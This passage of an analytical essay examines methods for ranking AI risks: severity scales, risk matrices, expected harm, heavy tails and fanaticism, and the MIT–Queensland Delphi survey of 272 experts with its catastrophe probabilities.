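Written descriptions make ratings more consistent, and they give rights and democracy a place in the order. They also imply exchange rates between harms. Level 3 begins at one death or $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so both boundaries equate a death with $1 million. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 a death. Both values are far below the $13 million a death that US departments use. Election interference is on the same level as a $10,000 theft, and an authoritarian takeover is on the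 same level as a $100 million loss. Few people would accept these equivalences if asked about them directly.

The scale also has a gap. Level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. When an event caused several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied. An attack that killed 50 people, cost $50 million and suppressed votes would therefore rate no higher than one that killed 50 people and did no other harm.

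The 13-category scale for reported incidents, mentioned in the first section, is a later version of this one. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model rates the incidents, and MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. That suggests the ratings are consistent, but they still depend on how the scale weighs different kinds of harm against each other.

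### Orders without quantities

People may agree that one harm is worse than another without agreeing on how much worse. An ordinal method uses only the order of severity. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) applies such a method to 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, each recording the kind of harm and the group affected.

They first rank nine groups by how serious it is for AI to harm them, from least to most serious: artists, the subjects of AI systems, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. They then draw a curve for each kind of harm. The horizontal axis shows the share of cases that affect groups up to a given rank, and the vertical axis shows that rank as a fraction of nine. The area under the curve is the score, between 0 and 1.

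The score is the average place of the people harmed, minus a half, all divided by nine. Political and economic harms score highest at 0.85 (an average place of about 8.2 out of 9), physical harms score 0.73, and financial and business harms score lowest at 0.51 (an average place of about 5.1). The number of cases in each category does not affect the ranking, so a kind of harm with ten cases can outrank one with a thousand.

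The method's main attraction is that nobody has to put a price on a right. But it ranks harms by who is harmed rather than how badly, so a misleading political advert seen by the general public ranks above a machine that kills a worker. Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative and invite users to supply their own.

The method is robust to small disagreements about whose suffering matters most, but not to large ones. To test how much the order of groups matters, Vei and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups, up to five times. The ranking of harms hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.97 between versions, but such small swaps are a mild test. When they allowed any order, the score for political and economic harms could be as low as 0.13 or as high as 0.86. Reversing the original order would change each score to 1 minus its old value, so political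 and economic harms would come last with 0.15 and financial harms would come first with 0.49.

### Scores on several criteria

Another approach is to score each risk on several criteria, give each criterion a weight and add up the weighted scores. Suppose an analyst scores impersonation fraud 4 out of 10 for scale, 2 for irreversibility and 9 for strength of evidence, and an AI-aided epidemic 9, 9 and 3. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, fraud ranks higher, by 6.1 to 6.0. If 0.1 of the weight moves from evidence to scale, the epidemic ranks higher, by 6.6 to 5.6. Stating the weights at least lets critics see exactly which one they dispute.

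The chip and AI company NVIDIA multiplies its scores instead. In the method that Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe for the company, the risk from a hazard is:

frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency gets a score from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms gets 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher scores for hazards that are permanent, instantaneous, hidden or random. The result lies between 1 and 64.

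On one reading of the categories, fraud would score 36 and a biological attack 9. Fraud is highly probable (4), intermittent (1), instantaneous (2), hard to detect (1) and random (2), which gives 4 × 3 × 3. The attack is very improbable (1), permanent (2), rapid (1), hard to detect (1) and random (2), which gives 1 × 3 × 3. Both get 3 for severity because the formula has no term for the number of people harmed. The frequency score, on the other hand, understates fraud, which may be a million times as common as a biological attack but can get at most four times the score.

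Cumulative harms also score low on severity. A permanent harm that arrives all at once gets 4, while one that builds up gradually gets 2.5, even if the final damage is the same. Gradual onset gives people time to respond, but this only makes a harm less severe if they use the time.

It is also unclear how NVIDIA arrives at the score for each component, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review. The company's own template gives disinformation a risk of 49, which no combination of the published scores can produce, perhaps because the template averages several ratings. Simkin and colleagues say the exact number matters less than the relative level of different risks, but the relative level is what a formula with no term for scale is most likely to get wrong.

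### Harms with no common measure

Some philosophers think that redesigning the scale cannot solve the problem because some harms are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them. Ziosi and colleagues note that economic losses, deaths, the erosion of trust and violations of rights may seem incommensurable when added up. They also report that discrimination and other rights harms are hard to estimate clearly even on rough qualitative scales.

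The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test for cases where neither option is better but the two are not equal. Suppose somebody cannot say which is worse, the arrest of an innocent man because of a face recognition error or the theft of $500 from each of 1,000 people. If the two were equally bad, raising the theft to $501 each would make the theft worse than the arrest. But most people would still be unable to say which is worse. So the harms were not equal, and no scale that gives each a single number can represent that judgement.

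The usual reply is that every budget implies a comparison anyway. Suppose an agency can spend $2 million either to prevent 40 wrongful arrests or to prevent $6 million of fraud. If it prevents the arrests, it treats each one as at least as bad as $150,000 of fraud, and if it prevents the fraud, it treats each arrest as no worse than that. An agency that refuses to put a dollar value on an arrest still has to choose, and its inconsistencies are harder to spot. Its spending might imply one value this year and a tenth of that the next without anyone noticing.

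This reply shows that choosing is unavoidable, but not that a correct price existed before the choice. The agency might have tossed a coin or followed a public vote, and an economist could still calculate an implied price afterwards. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests that such options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable but no exact ratio holds between them. An analyst who accepts this can still rank many harms by putting one above another when it is worse in every respect. The remaining pairs go to people with the authority to decide, with the competing considerations stated separately.

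Another response is to treat rights as limits that no benefit can outweigh. Risk managers already disagree about whether reducing one risk can make up for increasing another. One established principle allows this if the reduction is at least as large as the increase. Ziosi and colleagues ask whether a single unacceptable risk should instead make a whole AI model unacceptable, and they find no settled answer. Strict limits are also hard to apply under uncertainty. Almost any widely used AI system has some chance of violating someone's rights, so a limit of zero would forbid nearly all such systems. Any higher limit requires someone to decide how much risk to a right is tolerable, which again means weighing rights against benefits.

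### Adding likelihood

Once the severity of each harm is expressed in a common unit, expected harm combines severity with likelihood by summing probability × severity over all possible outcomes.

Take a harm of 10,000 units that is certain to happen this year, and a possible harm of 10 million units. The units could be DALYs or thousands of dollars, as long as both harms use the same ones and the probabilities cover the same period. The order depends entirely on the probability of the larger harm:

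| Probability of the larger harm | Its expected harm | Compared with the certain harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 units | One-tenth as large |
| 0.1% | 10,000 units | Equal |
| 1% | 100,000 units | Ten times as large |

Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent for an event that has never happened. Yet if the event would do 1,000 times as much harm as a certain one, its expected harm equals the certain harm at 0.1 per cent and is ten times as large at 1 per cent. AI specialists and superforecasters differ by nearly that much on the risk of extinction, with estimates eightfold apart.

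Uncertainty about severity matters in the same way, because the formula multiplies severity by probability. If the larger harm could be anywhere from 1 million to 100 million units, and its probability from 0.01 to 1 per cent, its expected harm lies between 100 and 1 million units. A single number from the middle of that range would look precise but give readers little information. The formula still shows how likely the larger harm would have to be for the order to change. This is useful because people can often judge whether a probability is above or below a given level even when they can't estimate it.

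Expected harm also measures only the average. It treats a certain loss of 10,000 lives as equal to a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 10 million. Some people would give priority to avoiding the second because a society might never recover from it. They can reasonably include the harm from such a collapse in the severity. They could also give large losses extra weight as a matter of principle, though they should then state the weight.

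### Risk matrices

Many organisations replace the formula with a risk matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood on one side and levels of severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or a rating such as "low", "medium" or "high". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows developers to report their estimates in this form. Ziosi and colleagues cite an example that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact.

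Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10 per cent. Very different risks can land in the same cell, and a smaller risk can be rated above a larger one. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than chance.

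*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) gives the example behind this last result. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each counts as "high" above 0.5. A hazard high on both is a high risk, one high on neither is a low risk, and the rest are medium. Suppose that every hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity.

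A hazard with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 has a true risk of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has a higher true risk, 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. Among hazards whose frequency and severity add up to 0.75, as these do, every medium hazard has a true risk below 0.125 and every low hazard has one of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore misranks every pair of one medium and one low hazard from this group, whereas a coin toss would rank half of the pairs correctly.

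Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the proof in plain language, points out that a matrix can misrank risks even when frequency and severity are unrelated. The relationship between the two matters for AI because the four cases in the first section follow Cox's pattern. The frauds are common and small, while the catastrophes are vast and either rare or unprecedented.

It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a risk matrix on 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's proof requires, and one "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix produced no outright errors with the real data, and the researchers had to generate extra data points to get one. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine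 them, which seems about right.

Many matrices also have avoidable mistakes. A review of published matrices from the Society of Petroleum Engineers found that most assigned colours inconsistently, and that some red cells represented less risk than yellow ones.

Another common mistake is to multiply the level numbers. Suppose each level of likelihood or severity is ten times the one below it. A hazard at likelihood 5 and severity 1 then has the same expected harm as one at likelihood 3 and severity 3, because its likelihood is 100 times higher and its severity 100 times lower. Multiplying the levels gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second. The correct method is to add them, which gives 6 for both. Multiplying ranks everyday frauds and rare catastrophes too low relative to hazards in the middle of the grid.

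### The open-ended top level

The highest level of a severity scale usually has no upper limit. On MIT FutureTech's scale, level 5 for physical harm covers outcomes from just over a million deaths to human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, the worst outcome in that level would kill roughly 8,000 times as many people as the mildest. Level 3, by comparison, runs from 1 death to 99.

Giving the same severity level to harms of very different sizes can reverse a ranking. Suppose one risk has a 1 per cent chance of killing 2 million people and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Both are at level 5 for severity, and the first is more likely, so any sensible matrix will rate it at least as high as the second. But the first has an expected toll of 20,000 deaths and the second 8 million, 400 times as many.

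Adding further levels to the scale at 10 million deaths, 100 million, 1 billion and extinction would fix this. Extinction probably deserves its own level anyway, because it also prevents all future generations from existing. Ethicists disagree sharply about how much worse that makes it. Those who count the lives of possible future generations in full regard extinction as far more than 8,000 times as bad as a million deaths. Others think nobody is harmed by not being born, so for them the loss of future generations adds little or nothing.

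### When rare outcomes dominate the average

When a harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are rare but so large that they account for much of the total, the average is a poor guide to what usually happens. Death tolls in wars and epidemics follow this pattern, and losses from cyberattacks probably do too.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI-aided cyberattacks, 990 cost $100,000 each, nine cost $10 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average is about $10.2 million, a hundred times the typical loss, and the single worst attack accounts for 98 per cent of the total. A researcher who studies 100 of the attacks at random has a 90 per cent chance of missing that one. If she misses it, she will probably conclude that the average is a few hundred thousand dollars or less, even if the incident records are completely accurate.

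The mathematics makes the problem worse. Statisticians often describe heavy tails with a power law, in which the chance that a harm exceeds some size x is:

(m ÷ x)^a

Here m is the smallest harm and the exponent a sets how quickly large harms become rare. If a is greater than 1, the average harm is m × a ÷ (a − 1). The average is twice the smallest harm when a is 2, 11 times when a is 1.1, and 21 times when a is 1.05. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

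Harm has a limit, because there are only so many people and so much property. But when the exponent is low, the average harm depends heavily on where that limit lies and on how likely events near it are. Nobody has observed those events, so more data on ordinary incidents does little to improve estimates of the average.

For a heavy-tailed harm, reporting the typical and extreme outcomes separately is better than giving one average. This matters more for some AI risks than for others. A biased hiring system harms applicants one by one, so the total harm is fairly predictable. A self-spreading cyberattack or an engineered epidemic can multiply, so past losses from such events are a much weaker guide to how bad the worst could be.

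### Do tiny probabilities of vast harm decide everything?

Ranking risks by expected harm can place a tiny chance of an enormous loss above a certain disaster, a result that philosophers call fanaticism and many people find absurd. Suppose someone claims that a small design choice in an AI system has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing 10 quadrillion future lives from existing. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, so avoiding it ranks above stopping a disaster that is certain to kill 9,000 people. Anyone can therefore make a speculative risk outrank a real harm by imagining a large enough loss.

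One reply is that the probability should fall as the claimed harm grows. Without evidence for either, a harm of 100 quadrillion lives should be judged less likely than one of 10 quadrillion, and on this view it is careless to keep the probability fixed as the number rises. This deals with many invented examples, but good evidence could still support a tiny probability of a vast harm.

A blunter solution is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a large risk can be divided into scenarios that each fall below the threshold. A 1 per cent risk of catastrophe might consist of 20,000 scenarios, each with a chance of one in 2 million, and the rule would ignore them all. The threshold therefore has to apply to the total probability of a group of scenarios, so the answer depends on how the analyst groups them.

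Assessors can also cap severity, so that losses beyond some point add nothing. If the cap were 10 billion lives, the one-in-a-trillion claim would have an expected loss of one-hundredth of a life. But all harms above the cap would then count equally, which is also the problem with an open-ended top level.

Some philosophers accept the fanatical result because they think the alternatives are worse. They start from the modest principle that a slightly less likely harm is worse if it is vastly larger. A 99 per cent chance of a million deaths is worse than a certainty of 1,000, a 98 per cent chance of a billion is worse still, and so on. Someone who agrees at every step ends up ranking a minute chance of an enormous harm as worse than a disaster that is sure to happen. To avoid this conclusion, they must find a step at which a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in severity, and no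 step looks like the right one.

The argument remains unresolved, but it affects the ranking of AI risks less than people sometimes assume. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about 30 million expected deaths among 8 billion people, without counting future generations. That probability, about 1 in 260, is not tiny in the relevant sense, since people buy insurance against less likely events. Critics who think the true figure is one in a billion disagree about the evidence, and they don't need the objection to fanaticism to make their case. The objection does apply to arguments that concede a minute probability and rely on trillions of future lives to make up for it. Some people would take precautions without estimating any probability, but that rule for acting under ignorance doesn't put the risks in order.

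### Extra weight for people who are worse off

A plain total treats a dollar or a year of life as equally important whoever loses it. A distributional weight changes this by counting harms to some people for more. For money, a common formula is:

weight = (reference income ÷ victim's income)^e

The exponent e sets how strongly the weight favours the poor. At 0, everybody counts the same.

Suppose one fraud takes $1 million in total from pensioners who live on $10,000 a year, and another takes $2 million from professionals who earn $80,000. With a reference income of $40,000 and an exponent of 1, the pensioners' losses have a weight of 4 and the professionals' a weight of 0.5. The weighted losses are then $4 million and $1 million, so the fraud against the pensioners ranks higher even though it took less money. With an exponent of 1.3, which UK Treasury guidance has used, the weighted losses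 are about $6.1 million and $0.8 million.

There are two separate reasons to use such weights. The first is that losing $1,000 does more damage to a person who has little, so the weight corrects a flaw in using money to measure harm. The second is prioritarianism, the moral view that harm to someone who is already badly off matters more, even when the loss of wellbeing is the same. An analyst who uses DALYs does not need the first correction but might still accept the second reason.

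Weighting harms by income misses other ways of being badly off. For example, it gives sexual deepfakes no extra priority for mostly targeting women and girls. Severity scores may already include vulnerability, and a further weight would then count it twice. The illustrative order in *AI Harmonics* places vulnerable groups below both government and the general public, contrary to the usual idea of priority.

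Weights of this kind matter most when the harms are of similar size. A factor of 4 or 6 can easily change the order of two frauds, or move discrimination against a poor minority above a larger loss to shareholders, but it can't change the order when one harm is 1,000 times larger. In an extinction, everyone dies, so there is nobody to favour. An epidemic that fell short of extinction would probably kill more people in countries with weak health systems, so the weights would raise its rank.

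## How do experts rank AI risks?

Most surveys of AI experts ask how dangerous AI is as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT and Queensland survey, instead had 272 experts from 37 countries judge 24 risks on one scale. Few other studies have compared so many AI risks directly. The results are useful, but the risks rank differently depending on which result one uses, and the probabilities are less informative than they seem.

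### How the survey worked

The survey used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and each expert can revise. Anonymity stops a famous or forceful person from swaying the group, and the exchange of reasons clears up disagreements caused only by different readings of a question. But some experts may move towards the group's view just because others hold it, which is hard to distinguish from learning from the others' reasons.

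The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Between rounds they saw charts of the answers, other experts' comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. One expert raised a rating of schools' vulnerability from "minimally" to "highly" after reading what others had written. Another argued at length against the view, reported in one of the summaries, that AI has no goals of its own.

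Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the panel included risk specialists from financial firms and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Only nine experts said they worked for a leading AI company.

For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

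A risk's mean severity is the average of the severity levels, weighted by the points each level gets. In the example in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the five levels get 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points, so the mean is 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55.

### Which risks came out highest

The first five rows of the table list the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. Environmental harm and inequality had lower means, but they are among the five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations. The last row is the closest match to loss of human control.

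| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) | The same chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |
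| Environmental harm | Below 3.44 | Over 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Below 3.44 | Over 10% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Below 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI system's own aims or an accident.

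The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. With mitigations, it still gave every risk a chance above 5 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and the answer cannot be calculated from these figures. With 18 risks that each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but 10 per cent if they all depended on the same event.

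The top five risks are nearly tied on mean severity, with only 0.05 points between the first and the fifth. If the experts had moved an average of 5 of their 100 points for false information up one severity level, false information would have tied with dangerous capabilities.

### How the order changes with the measure

Two risks with the same mean severity can differ greatly in how likely they are to be catastrophic. Suppose experts divide 100 points among five severity levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They assign 0, 10, 35, 50 and 5 points to the levels for one risk, and 5, 15, 30, 25 and 25 for another. Both risks have a mean severity of 3.5, but the second is five times as likely to be catastrophic.

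The mean also treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no larger than the step from negligible to minor. But the severe level starts at a financial loss of $100 million, and the catastrophic level at $100 billion. If we count each level at its minimum loss, the expected harm is about $5 billion for the first risk and about $25 billion for the second. Nearly all of both totals comes from the catastrophic level, so anyone who ranks risks by expected harm should look mainly at the chance of catastrophe.

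On that measure, the two highest risks are dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics falls behind them, although it is level with them on the mean. AI pursuing its own goals (about 17 per cent) and governance failure (about 14 per cent) move ahead of false information. These differences are uncertain. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly, even though the first estimate is 1.7 times the second.

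The order changes again if the measure is the risk left after mitigation. Competitive dynamics drops from 16.6 to 7 per cent, and environmental harm and inequality move into the top five. The experts gave some reasons in their comments: data centres will go on using energy, inequality has deep roots in the economy, and the companies that build AI are often best placed to profit from it.

MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an online companion to the study, sorts the risks by how far mitigations reduce their mean severity between the two scenarios. This drop may not measure tractability, meaning how much a risk falls for a given amount of added effort. Saeri and colleagues warn that a large drop could have three causes: safeguards may work better against that risk, they may already be on the way, or the risk may have had further to fall because its starting figure was high.

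The last explanation does not fully account for competitive dynamics. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while the chance from dangerous capabilities, which started higher, fell by 44 per cent. Some experts may have thought it easier to restrain a race between developers than to contain a dangerous capability. One suggested that developers could set up a shared insurance company and police each other through it. But the experts did not all have the same safeguards in mind. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigation scenario in one sentence because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would sway the answers.

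The 272 experts could each pick up to three main concerns, and 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. If every expert had made three choices and these had been spread evenly across the risks, 12.5 per cent would have chosen each one. The leading risk therefore had about twice an even share, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose it.

The biggest mismatch Saeri and colleagues point out is for overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI and trusting it where that is unsafe. It ranked 8th as a concern but 20th by severity. They suggest that experts may have chosen prominent risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale missed something that mattered to them. The second explanation looks plausible, because none of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers mental health or the loss of judgement. Experts could record harm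 from dependence only if it led to deaths, financial losses or another listed harm.

Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation all rank in the top five by mean severity, by risk left after mitigation and by concern. They also have the three highest chances of catastrophe in the table. This agreement is better evidence of the panel's views than any risk's exact rank in a single list.

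### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The experts also rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. Vulnerability combined a group's contact with AI and how badly the harm would affect it. Responsibility combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a role in causing the harm.

The panel judged AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but gave them moderate responsibility at most. It assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations), with medians of 4 or 5. It judged companies that supply computing power and data to be among the least vulnerable, usually with a median of 2.

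People who can reduce a harm have less reason to prioritise it if it falls mostly on others, a problem economists call moral hazard. Saeri and colleagues point out that passengers are similarly exposed to aircraft makers' mistakes, but mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability give the makers strong reasons to be careful. They think such arrangements for AI are missing or at an early stage.

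The panel usually rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, however, because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. The ratings don't measure whether these pressures give developers enough incentive to act.

Experts agreed more often about who is extremely vulnerable than about who is moderately vulnerable. Their ratings met the study's test of consensus in 81 per cent of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable".

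Some disagreements about responsibility were moral, so more data would not settle them. One expert compared regulators to judges, who hold criminals to account but are not responsible for the crimes. Another argued that makers of solar panels owe nothing to coal miners who lose their jobs, so the duty to call-centre workers lies with the employers who replace them with chatbots. These disagreements also show a weakness in the survey question, which collected one score for causing a harm, being able to prevent it and having a duty to prevent it, even though someone may be able to prevent a harm that they neither caused nor have a duty to prevent.

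The panel judged information, finance and national security to be the industries most exposed to AI risks. It gave finance a high score for fraud, and health care high scores for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

The finding that 18 risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe depends on a broad definition of catastrophe, which starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. US departments value a life at $13 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to only about 7,700 deaths. A risk can therefore qualify much more easily through financial losses than through deaths.

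Some experts' comments show that they thought about it this way. One wrote that cyberattacks already exceed the catastrophic level, which this expert put at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years. Another comment used the same figure for AI-aided financial scams. A third expert noted that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would count as catastrophic, even if AI had made society richer overall.

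Each expert gave one set of points per risk and scenario, covering all ten kinds of harm together, so nobody can tell how much of the 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks reflects a fear of mass deaths and how much reflects the cost of cybercrime. Quoting the figure as a one-in-five chance of a million deaths would be a serious misreading.

Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. They suggest, for example, that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. But they argue that comparing such different risks required some scale, and that agreeing on a better one would take a separate Delphi study. They tested the scale on six experts beforehand and raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some harms already exceeded $10 billion a year. They knew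 this left a gap in the scale, but decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the survey harder to answer.

This is a fair defence of the scale, but it weakens one of the study's conclusions. Saeri and colleagues call 10 per cent a reference level and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. Yet they also write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. They cite two, both American guidelines for dams, where engineers judge whether a particular structure might fail and kill people. Losses added up across a whole economy are a different kind of quantity, so a limit for dams does not transfer directly to them.

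Experts also had to decide what to compare AI with. One asked whether harm meant all the damage in which AI plays a part, or only the extra damage compared with a world without AI. The example was a statistical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, which makes them miss out on transplants. The alternative to the formula is a costly blood test that the same patients might never get.

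Vasco Grilo, a reader of Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), similarly asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every cause of harm and not just AI. If not, AI may be associated with existing dangers without making them much worse. Suppose the chance of $100 billion in losses from cyberattacks were 20 per cent with AI and 18 per cent without it. AI would then be involved in a 20 per cent risk but would have added only 2 percentage points to it.

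### Who answered, and what nobody asked

Saeri and colleagues sent 826 invitations to people in their own database or recommended by experts, and 163 recipients (20 per cent) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form or joined through professional networks. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to accept such an invitation. The panel was also 68 per cent male, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America.

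The researchers acknowledge all of this. They chose specialists because they thought general forecasters would not know enough to distinguish 24 technical risks. They also say the results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but this is weak support, because dividing the estimates by ten would turn a 20 per cent chance into 2 per cent and bring all 24 risks far below 10 per cent.

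Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so different people rated different risks. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, part of the difference between two risks' ratings comes from differences between the groups who rated them.

A few extreme answers can also shift a small group's average substantially. For illustration, if 31 of the 34 environmental raters had given a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other three had given 80 per cent, the average would have been about 12 per cent, the same as the published figure with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

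The scale was particularly unsuited to "AI welfare", one of the 24 risks, which concerns harm to AI systems that might be able to suffer. None of the ten kinds of harm applied to AI systems, so experts were told to adapt the column for human rights, which many found difficult. One expert thought the risk almost certainly did not exist, but that if it did, the suffering could far exceed that of all factory farming. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and warn readers not to take its low ratings to mean that it is unimportant. However, the claim that all 24 risks have more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe still includes it, so it would be safer to limit that claim to the other 23. The scale also left out harm to animals, except through damage to ecosystems.

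The most important omission for setting priorities is tractability. The experts did not say which safeguards would work, what they would cost or what side effects they would have. Saeri and colleagues concede that their ranking reflects only perceived danger. They note that a severe risk that nobody can reduce may need a different response from a moderate risk that is easy to reduce, and they propose a further Delphi study on safeguards.

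In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery, a co-author of the study, says the team does not claim that these harms will definitely happen, only that experts think they deserve attention now. The study supports that claim much better than it supports any particular probability of harm.

### How the public's concerns compare

Members of the public, whom the panel judged among the most exposed, did not take part in the ranking. The Pew Research Center put similar questions to both sides in *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In 2024 it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts based in the United States. It asked how concerned they were about several possible effects of AI, and these are the shares who were "extremely" or "very" concerned:

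| Possible effect of AI | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The two groups largely agreed about inaccurate information and bias, but the public was more than twice as likely to be highly concerned about jobs. Saeri and colleagues' MIT and Queensland panel was closer to the public on jobs, and still placed inequality and unemployment among its five highest risks after mitigation. The choice of experts probably explains much of the difference between the panel and Pew's experts. Pew found its experts through AI conferences, so many of them build or study AI systems, while the 66 panel members who rated inequality and unemployment had named it as one of their specialities.

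The questions differed as well. Pew's respondents could say they were very concerned about everything on the list, since they did not have to choose between items, estimate a probability or consider a fixed period. Their answers show how widespread each worry is, but not which harm people would want the government to tackle first.

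## Should the largest risk be addressed first?

The MIT and Queensland panel ranked AI risks only by how dangerous they are. An agency that wants to prevent as much harm as possible should spend its next dollar where it will prevent the most harm, which may not be on the largest risk.

*Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, by the economist Hammitt, uses three hypothetical risks to show why the largest should not always be addressed first. A is the largest risk, followed by B and then C. But a little extra money reduces C the most, then A, then B, so it is best spent in that order.

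Size is still a fair guide when the largest risks are also the ones that each extra dollar reduces most. Hammitt expects this to be roughly true when protecting people costs about the same for each risk. Ranking actions would be better, but it takes much more information, including what each safeguard costs, how well it works and which other risks it makes worse. Nobody has that information yet for many AI risks, so people rank the risks instead.

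### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, compare problems on three factors. Scale is the amount of harm at stake, tractability is how far added effort lowers it, and neglectedness is how little effort already goes into reducing it. A common version of the method multiplies the three:

harm prevented per extra dollar = (harm prevented ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra dollars)

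The first bracket is scale, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. Tractability has a slightly unusual meaning here because the formula measures added effort as a percentage of existing effort.

Suppose fraud has an expected harm of $10 billion a year and institutions spend $500 million a year fighting it. Spending 1 per cent more ($5 million) would cut the harm by 0.1 per cent ($10 million), so each extra dollar prevents $2 of harm. Suppose also that an AI-aided epidemic has an expected harm of $2 billion a year and institutions spend $20 million a year on preventing it. Spending 1 per cent more ($200,000) would cut the harm by 0.05 per cent ($1 million), so each extra dollar prevents $5 of harm. The epidemic is the smaller risk and responds less to a given percentage increase in spending, but it should get the next dollar because so little is being spent on it.

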